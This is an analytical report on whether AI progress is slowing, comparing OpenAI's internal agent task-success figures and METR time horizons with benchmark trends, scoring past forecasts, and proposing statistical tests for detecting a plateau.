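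Some of the best evidence on real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which reported how often AI agents completed the tasks that the company's researchers gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

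Success varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from its report that appear in TechRadar and in a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
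| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Ease of checking does not explain this order well. Coding for the systems that run finished models ranks last, even though a program can test whether the code runs and how fast. Communication ranks near the top, though judging its quality is partly a matter of taste. Agents may fail at the coding because it involves large, unfamiliar systems with many unwritten requirements. Real work is often difficult in this way even when its results are easy to check.

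OpenAI described how it estimates success in an earlier report of the same name, *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It used an AI classifier to label whether the agent had succeeded in each session and to sort tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removed much of the work that is hardest to check, so the figures are better evidence about messy tasks with a known result than about tasks where success is in dispute.

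Changes in what researchers delegate could also move the success rate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and coding tasks, where agents succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of the total, overall success rises from 41% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges this problem, and its September report shows notable growth in both monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But OpenAI also reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would push the success rate down, so the net effect could go either way.

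Agents achieve much more with some human help. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If half of all successes need help, the success rate with help is double the rate without it. This helps explain why OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, even though its agents still fail at most half-day tasks on their own.

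### Tests of judgement

METR tested judgement more directly in a November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

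There are signs of improvement on this work too. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". If both this rating and the staff's verdict are right, a model can clear the bar without being useful. The two ratings also cannot give a growth rate, because nobody knows how much improvement lies between them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

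OpenAI's researchers describe a similar pattern in their own work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that the company asked them where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

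These are the recollections of a few people, and two months is a short time, but they suggest that the researchers' advantage in ideas has begun to shrink in one area. One researcher had "no confidence" that the advantage would last. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people must review closely. An assistant without good judgement can still be very useful if someone else supplies the judgement. When OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between its newest internal model and a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024, 27 chose the newest model.

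### Benchmark horizons against workplace horizons

Naam argued on 21 November that the popular charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimated 80% time horizons from OpenAI's data and from figures Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, then compared them with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

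The gap is even larger when Naam compares the workplace figures with the best models available on 1 September. Their 80% horizon on benchmarks is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply workplace horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing how slowly OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October. Naam concludes that forecasters should rely less on benchmarks now that workplace data exist. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated METR's and Epoch's trends to predict that very capable AI would arrive early.

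One of the three objections Naam lists is that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) may be the wrong way to connect the two kinds of data. Naam estimates the benchmark side of the comparison by converting ECI scores into task lengths, and that conversion is hard to check for the newest models. But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the conversion would have to be off by about 25 points to remove the gap, which is more than the best score rose from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Conversion errors could easily shrink the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

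Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses almost no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. But Anthropic would need a lead of about 20 months to close a 33-fold gap at one doubling every four months, and its best public model roughly tied with OpenAI's on the ECI in November. METR's assessment of Anthropic cannot show whether the company has such a lead, because it is heavily redacted and its estimate of a doubled pace comes from scores on well-specified tests.

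The last objection is that some workplace tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to fix a fault that does not exist or to use a file that it has no permission to open. METR's tasks are meant to be solvable. OpenAI's agents succeed on 86% of tasks that take less than 15 minutes, so at most 14% of those can be impossible. If 14% of longer tasks were impossible too, leaving out the impossible tasks would about double the 80% horizon, by a rough calculation from the October success rates. The gap would still be about 17-fold, down from 33-fold. The correction would be larger if long tasks were impossible more often than short ones.

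Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could matter more than any of these. The human times in METR's suite come mostly from people new to a project. On tasks from METR's own code, such newcomers took about ten times as long as METR's engineers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the project, a task that OpenAI counts as 12 minutes might take a newcomer two hours. A tenfold difference would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 3.

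OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original suite, so there is little doubt that a gap exists. Its size is much less certain, and Naam's ratios probably overstate it.

### A lower level or slower growth?

A gap in level between workplace and benchmark horizons is not evidence for or against an inflection point. If workplace horizons were always one thirty-third as long as benchmark horizons, both would double at the same pace, and workplace horizons would reach each milestone about 20 months later.

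Gaps this large are not unusual. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to see and use a computer screen than on software and research tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It also estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about 2 minutes. We can't tell from these figures whether progress is slowing.

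Slower growth would matter more, and OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough estimate of it. Suppose that success declines with task length according to METR's formula, and that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. Fitting a separate curve to each month then gives these horizons:

| Success rate required | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
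|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | About 14 hours | 3 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

For comparison, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If every 5 points corresponds to a doubling of task length, task length would double about every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months that some forecasters read from METR's chart. Workplace horizons grew somewhat more slowly than that at a 50% success rate and hardly grew at 80%.

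The rows differ because the agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours, so success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. Perhaps agents increasingly fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading the request. METR also reports that in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

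Marcus objects that a chart based on 50% success does not measure reliability, but on METR's suite the 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If reliability is growing much more slowly on real work, employers will have to keep checking agents' results even as the agents take on longer tasks.

But the estimate for 80% is fragile, because it uses data on tasks of two to eight hours to calculate a horizon of a few minutes. Lower success on the longer tasks would have made the agents look more reliable on short ones. If success on the longer tasks had been 30% in October instead of 35%, the calculated 80% horizon would have risen to 36 minutes and its doubling time would have been under five months. Naam also finds slow growth at 80%, so the pattern may be real. But OpenAI shut down and then restricted part of its research environment in July, in the middle of the period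 Naam examined, which could have changed both the tasks researchers delegated and how often agents succeeded.

The gap could widen without progress on real work having passed an inflection point. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and workplace horizons every eight, a 33-fold gap would grow to 66-fold in eight months, even though both trends were exponential. An inflection point requires the workplace trend to slow relative to its own past. Figures for March and October give only one growth rate, and a forecaster needs at least two to see a change.

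## How have past forecasts fared, and what should a forecaster assume by default?

Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, although the boldest scenarios overestimated it. People who announced a plateau have been especially inaccurate. A forecaster with no good model of what drives AI should assume a 50% chance that the current pace will change within a little over two years.

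### Plateaus called too early

Solar power is the best-known example outside AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes annual projections in its *World Energy Outlook*. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted many years of them against what happened. As Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten describes the chart, the IEA repeatedly projected that the amount of solar power added each year would level off or even dip, but it kept growing at the same rate.

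The curve of total capacity stops steepening when yearly additions level off, so each edition put the inflection point of total solar capacity close to its own publication date. Fitting a logistic curve to noisy data tends to give the same result. The IEA presents its main scenarios as the result of governments' stated policies and doesn't call them forecasts, but anyone who used them as forecasts was wrong in the same direction for years.

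United Nations projections of birth rates have a similar record. In countries where the birth rate was falling steadily, the UN kept projecting that the decline would soon slow, but the rate kept falling at the same pace. A birth rate can't go below zero, so the decline had to slow eventually. Alexander thinks the rate may have levelled off in South Korea in 2025, while rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling. His remaining example is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data, which newer models exceeded within weeks.

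People have also said several times that language models had hit a wall. In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later and roughly doubled GPT-3's score on the MMLU exam. The title was wrong as a forecast that progress would stall, but Marcus was arguing mainly that bigger networks would not become reliable or reason soundly, and a higher exam score does not refute that.

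In November 2024, several news outlets reported that OpenAI and its rivals were getting disappointing gains from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 the next month. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, from 55% to 71.7%. The reports were probably right that pretraining was bringing OpenAI little improvement at the time, but it was a mistake to infer that AI progress as a whole would slow down.

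Doubts returned after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* that current AI had not hit a wall, and that developers would have many ways forward even if it did. That October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that human-level AI was about a decade away. In December he tried the new coding agents and wrote that programming was being "dramatically refactored", according to Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C*. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had concluded that AI was in a slump, also publicly reversed his view. In February 2026 METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #157*, took as a sign of faster progress than expected. METR later corrected the estimate to about 12 hours.

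Karpathy's remark is a weak example of a failed plateau forecast. Someone can expect human-level AI to take ten years and also expect rapid progress throughout, and better coding agents don't show that the ten-year estimate was wrong.

### Growth expected too soon

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought progress might become very fast that year. In that scenario, developers would greatly expand reinforcement learning, and METR's 50% time horizon would reach 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress was still far slower than in the fast scenario, and Greenblatt thought a one-off jump with o3 might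 explain the speed-up.

Greenblatt therefore cut the probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected doubling times of about 170 days for the next two years. That forecast soon looked too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer task suite, a 170-day doubling time gives about 7.5 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, but METR estimated about 12. It gives about 9 hours when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March, but METR estimated at least 16. The first gap is within the measurement error, but the second is harder to attribute to it. So the 8-hour horizon arrived about six months later than in the fast scenario. In the discussion below *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Greenblatt reported having "updated towards faster progress".

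Two authors of the *AI 2027* scenario went through a similar reversal on a larger scale. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland gave an even chance of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. They now define this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though their oldest forecasts used looser definitions. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026):

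| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2025 both authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but neither confidently predicted it. A forecaster can think one year is the most likely and still put the median (the even-odds date) well after it, because the many later years add up to more probability. Newspapers mistakenly reported the later dates of January 2026 as a retreat from a confident prediction. Both medians did move several years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and then a year and a half earlier in the next three months. In November 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again and forecast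 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Some of these moves came from judgement as much as from data. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, because METR's new suite and newer models showed a faster trend. But Kokotajlo had also assumed that an AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years of work to replace a company's programmers, and he lowered this to one year after Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of 4 months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

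The AI 2027 scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 13 months after publication would take about 20 months. The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

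In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in how the group graded its predictions, because it dropped its old ones for mid-2025 benchmark scores, including the one for SWE-bench Verified.

Anthropic's forecast has not yet been resolved. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. AI has since settled famous open problems in mathematics, but at Anthropic it still mostly assists human researchers.

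### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

A forecaster who wants to know which error has been more common needs more than anecdotes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made since early 2025, along with a survey from December 2024. Some came from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and included his own forecasts:

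| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annual revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading developers | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |
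| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers' median) | 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company heads predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The mathematics result surprised nearly everyone. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus dismissed his prediction as "pure fantasy".

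Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated gains at low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%. When scores are low and the odds of a right answer grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

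The LEAP panel's record on LiveCodeBench Pro supports his verdict, although the size of the miss is uncertain. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. Todd's figure for the end of 2025 is much higher, at 53%, but the benchmark's problems change over time, so the two figures may come from different problem sets.

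Todd's collection is a weaker sample than the length of the table suggests. Only five of the forecasts he scored were formal forecasts of his own, and three of those came out within his stated range. The benchmark questions lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best, and they cover a single period. If training for reasoning sped up progress on all of these tests at once, a forecaster who missed that change would be wrong on every row, and those errors would not be independent.

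Forecasts were more mixed in a survey reviewed by Epoch AI, in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly right on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, predicting 62% when the actual score was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified they predicted 88%, which was too high, as the best score was 80.9%. Some respondents had reasoned that scores on the steep part of an S-curve usually shoot up to the maximum, so a forecaster can also go wrong by assuming that the steep part will last.

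These respondents were an unusual group, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Yet even they underestimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when it turned out to be $30.4 billion.

Before the current boom, forecasters may instead have expected AI to progress too fast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of this bias. Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy should be considered separately. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the promised growth and job losses are. Todd agrees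 that large effects on output and employment have not appeared, but most forecasters had not expected them by now.

The record of past forecasts supports a modest correction. Forecasters who lowered their estimates towards an older, slower trend did worse than those who extended the recent one. Those who predicted a further sharp acceleration often expected progress too soon.

### Expecting a trend to last as long again

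In May 2026, Alexander proposed a default for people who distrust every model of AI progress. If a forecaster knows nothing about what drives a trend, the best guess is that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Alexander calls this Lindy's Law.

He illustrates this with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other 10 minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should think the second is far more likely to erupt within the hour. For the first to erupt that soon, the visitor would have to have arrived in the last hour of a wait of more than 100,000 years.

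The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a forecaster encounters a trend at a random point in its life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Call the trend's age T. It will end within a further time x only if T is already more than T/(T + x) of its whole life, and the chance of that is

P(ends within x) = 1 - T/(T + x)

The chance is one half when x equals T, so the median time remaining equals the trend's age. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it would end within two years was therefore 1 - 7/9, or 22%.

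This formula describes a Pareto distribution, whose tail of very large values is so long here that the mean time remaining is infinite. Alexander's claim that a process lasts as long again "on average" is therefore true only of the median. A mean of seven years would require a distribution with a thinner tail, and the chance of an end within two years would then be 1 - (7/9)², or about 40%. Alexander wonders what it means to assume a Pareto distribution for AI.

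The choice of start date matters even more. These figures apply the original formula in December 2026:

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance that it ends within two years | Even chance that it ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | 20% | Late 2034 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 2.25 years | 47% | Early 2029 |
| Faster progress at Anthropic, October 2025 | 1.2 years | 63% | Early 2028 |

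Alexander counts from 2019, but his own wording supports a later start. He writes that the expected wait before a mysterious trend changes shape is the time since its last change, and METR's trend changed shape in 2024. Counting from 2019 makes sense for asking whether AI will keep improving quickly at all, but September 2024 is the better start for asking whether the present doubling time will hold. With that start, the chance of a change is 31% over one year and close to 50% over two.

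The 47% chance of a change of pace within two years includes the possibility that AI-run research speeds progress up. The chance of a slowdown in that time is therefore 47% minus the probability a forecaster gives to a speedup. AI could also improve a great deal before the pace changes. If the doubling time stayed at 4 months for another 27 months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 100-fold.

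### Objections to the default

Alexander's examples don't show how often plateau forecasts are wrong, because he picked them as notable cases of misidentified S-curves, and nobody compiles a similar list of correctly predicted plateaus. Plenty of trends did flatten. Processor clock speeds, for example, rose for decades and then nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, so a 2004 forecast that they were about to level off would have been right. Alexander acknowledges that it is just as easy to make fun of people who extrapolate too far. One of his three examples is the AI trend itself, which can't serve as independent evidence about how AI trends behave. The other two, solar and birth-rate projections, do show that experts can repeat the same mistake for many years.

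The formula doesn't depend on those examples, but it does assume that the forecaster arrives at a random moment, which is rarely true. For example, a wedding guest who used it would predict a very short marriage, because guests are invited for the first day. People pay most attention to a trend when its gains are large and visible, and on a logistic curve gains are largest around the inflection point. If interest in AI follows the size of its gains, people would tend to ask about S-curves near the inflection point, and the formula would make the trend look more durable than it is. Alexander does not address this. The bias is probably modest for AI, because people have been asking this question since at least 2022, through several years of growth.

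The most important objection is that AI is not a black box. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to predict it, and offers the rule only to people who lack that understanding. He argues that anyone who claims to have a model should be able to say what it assumes about data centres and better algorithms, and where existing models such as the AI Futures Project's go wrong. Someone without a model should explain why they reject the default. This is a fair demand, but it applies equally to people who expect the trend to continue.

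Alexander does not rely on the rule for his own forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His reasons for the later dates include a possible shortage of computing power around 2028 and the chance that AI might not be able to learn continuously on the job. AI could also arrive sooner by speeding up its own development, a possibility he calls one of the biggest gaps in his model.

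Spending on AI is easier to predict than new discoveries. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham's observation that AI insiders believe they need several new discoveries and expect to make them because they have made them at a steady rate so far. So even insiders are using something like Alexander's rule for discoveries. But Anthropic's computing budget cannot keep growing fourfold a year much beyond 2029, however long the trend has already lasted. A forecaster who dates the trend from 2019 and accepts an even chance of unchanged growth until 2034 is ignoring this limit, unless they also expect better algorithms or AI-run research to make up for slower growth in spending.

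## What evidence would show a turn, and what is risked by planning on either outcome?

The best evidence of a coming plateau would be a doubling time that keeps getting longer over several leading models, including unreleased ones, while developers keep increasing the computing power they use. With measurements as noisy as today's, that evidence would take about a year to collect. Investors and governments have to make some decisions sooner, so they also need to know the consequences of wrongly planning for a plateau or for continued progress.

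### Signs of flattening

| Sign | Strength | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time keeps lengthening over several leading models, on tests with room for higher scores | Strong | Developers may have slowed down on purpose |
| Each extra unit of compute brings a smaller gain | Strong, but the data are rarely public | The gains may be in skills that the tests miss |
| Unreleased models slow down too | Strong, but the data are rarely public | Developers may have paused training |
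| New methods stop raising the ceilings of training runs | Moderate | A very different method may still work |
| One training run levels off at its predicted ceiling | Weak | The next run may have a higher ceiling |
| Developers' revenue grows more slowly | Weak | Developers may lack the chips to serve more customers |
| One leading model disappoints | Very weak | The result may be a measurement error |

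A single rise in the doubling time isn't enough to show a plateau, because growth may have settled at a slower but steady pace. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* charts such a path, with the doubling time going from about 3.5 months back to 7 by the end of 2026. On a logistic curve with an early doubling time of 4 months, the doubling time would keep lengthening. It would be 8 months at the inflection point, 12 months four months after that point, and 36 months a year after it. A forecaster who sees the doubling time go from 4 months to 8 should therefore wait for the next few models before calling it a plateau.

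Smaller gains per unit of compute would be strong evidence of a turn, because a shortage of money reduces how much compute developers use but not how much they gain from each unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a related measure that METR has tried. It compares how much an AI agent and a person would each have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the amount at which the two cost the same, and below it the AI is cheaper.

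METR tested AI-run research on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. If the horizon stopped rising with later models, AI-run research would look less likely to start another curve. But this is one contest, and its participants had already made training more than 20 times as fast, so further gains may be hard for anyone to find.

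A single training run that levels off, as Khatri and colleagues' largest run did, shows little about the field as a whole. The evidence would be stronger if several teams changed their methods, problems and base models and still couldn't raise the level at which performance plateaus.

Companies choose what to publish, so a slowdown could stay hidden, just as Anthropic's recent acceleration was hard to see without its unreleased models. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Publishing these would also help reveal a plateau. OpenAI's internal capability index shows no slowdown so far. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, it has risen slightly faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's public index has since late 2024.

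Revenue is a poor guide to whether AI progress is slowing, because revenue growth was bound to slow whether or not the models kept improving. Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annual growth rate of 81-fold, but doubted that this could last because Anthropic would not have enough compute to serve so many customers.

### A test between two curves

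Suppose that task length has been doubling every 4 months, and a forecaster wants to know whether it has just reached its inflection point. If t is the number of months from now, the two possibilities are:

exponential growth = 2^(t/4)

logistic growth = 2 / (1 + 2^(-t/4))

Both give growth as a multiple of today's level. The forecaster waits, takes one new measurement and asks which curve makes it more likely.

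What evidence would show a turn depends on the measurement error. METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of roughly a factor of two.

Let d be the gap between the two curves, counted in doublings. If errors follow a bell curve on this scale and the measurement falls exactly on the true curve, it favours that curve by exp(d²/2) to 1:

| Time from now | Exponential growth | Logistic growth | Gap in doublings | Odds in favour of the true curve |
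|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.94 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.17 | 10 to 1 |

A measurement at six months would provide little evidence for either curve. Someone who gave the logistic curve a 20% chance would raise that to 28% if the six-month reading fell exactly on it, or to 72% if the 12-month reading did. Most readings won't fall exactly on either curve, and the measurement would favour the wrong one about 32% of the time at six months and 14% at 12 months.

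Treating today's level as known inflates these odds. If today's measurement has an independent error of the same size, the odds drop to 1.2 to 1 at six months and 3.2 to 1 at 12 months. Testing the old and new models on the same tasks cancels some of the error, so the real odds probably lie between the two sets of odds.

More precise measurements would help. If the typical error were a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, and today's level were known, one measurement would give odds of 3.6 to 1 at six months and nearly 1,000 to 1 at 12 months. Measuring four models instead of one would raise odds of 1.6 to 1 to about 6 to 1 if the errors were unrelated, but measurements of models on the same tasks share some of their errors.

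The test is also much easier than the real problem, because it includes only two possible futures. If the doubling time went back to 7 months, growth after a year would be 3.3-fold. A single reading then would distinguish this slower exponential from the logistic curve with odds of only 1.5 to 1. After two years, the slower exponential would have grown 10.8-fold and the logistic curve just under twofold, and the odds would reach 20 to 1.

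Forecasters can prepare for such a test by writing down their expectations in advance. In January 2026, for example, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of more than about 15 hours. Given that forecast, a reliable figure of 10 hours in December would have been a sign of slowing. But in February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

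Epoch AI's method of scoring competing curves on later data would also work if one of the curves had a ceiling. The scoring should give more weight to errors at 12 months, which Epoch also calculated, than to errors at six months.

### Slowdowns without a technical limit

Scores could flatten because companies or governments decide to slow down, or because money runs out. On a chart of public models, this would look the same as a technical limit. Other data could tell them apart:

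| Cause | Unreleased models | Compute used | Gain per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Slow down | Keeps growing at first | Falls |
| Companies keep their best models to themselves | Keep improving | Keeps growing | Unchanged |
| Companies or governments pause training | Slow down | Stops growing | Unchanged |
| Money or chips run short | Slow down | Grows more slowly | Unchanged |

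A deliberate slowdown is a real possibility. Chan and Huamani report that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. But a public call is weak evidence that anyone has slowed down, and METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company's progress was accelerating.

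A short pause in progress could make the test above wrongly favour a logistic curve. If progress stopped completely for six months and then resumed with its old doubling time of 4 months, growth over the year would be 2.8-fold. An accurate measurement would then favour the logistic curve over the uninterrupted exponential by about 2.5 to 1, even though there is no ceiling. The doubling time after the pause would reveal the mistake by returning to 4 months instead of lengthening.

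The causes can also combine. Investors who see weaker gains may cut their funding, so a technical slowdown could first appear as a smaller budget.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, uses passenger aircraft as its example of progress that stalled. Speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. The limit was partly economic, as it was for the aircraft speed record. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few people would pay for it. A forecaster who mistook 500 knots for a technical limit would still have predicted the speed of almost every passenger flight since.

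### The cost of counting on further progress

Companies have already committed huge sums on the assumption that demand for AI will keep growing. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments would take all of its revenue for about 13 years. If revenue doubled every year, they would take just under three years, and if it grew by 20% a year, between six and seven.

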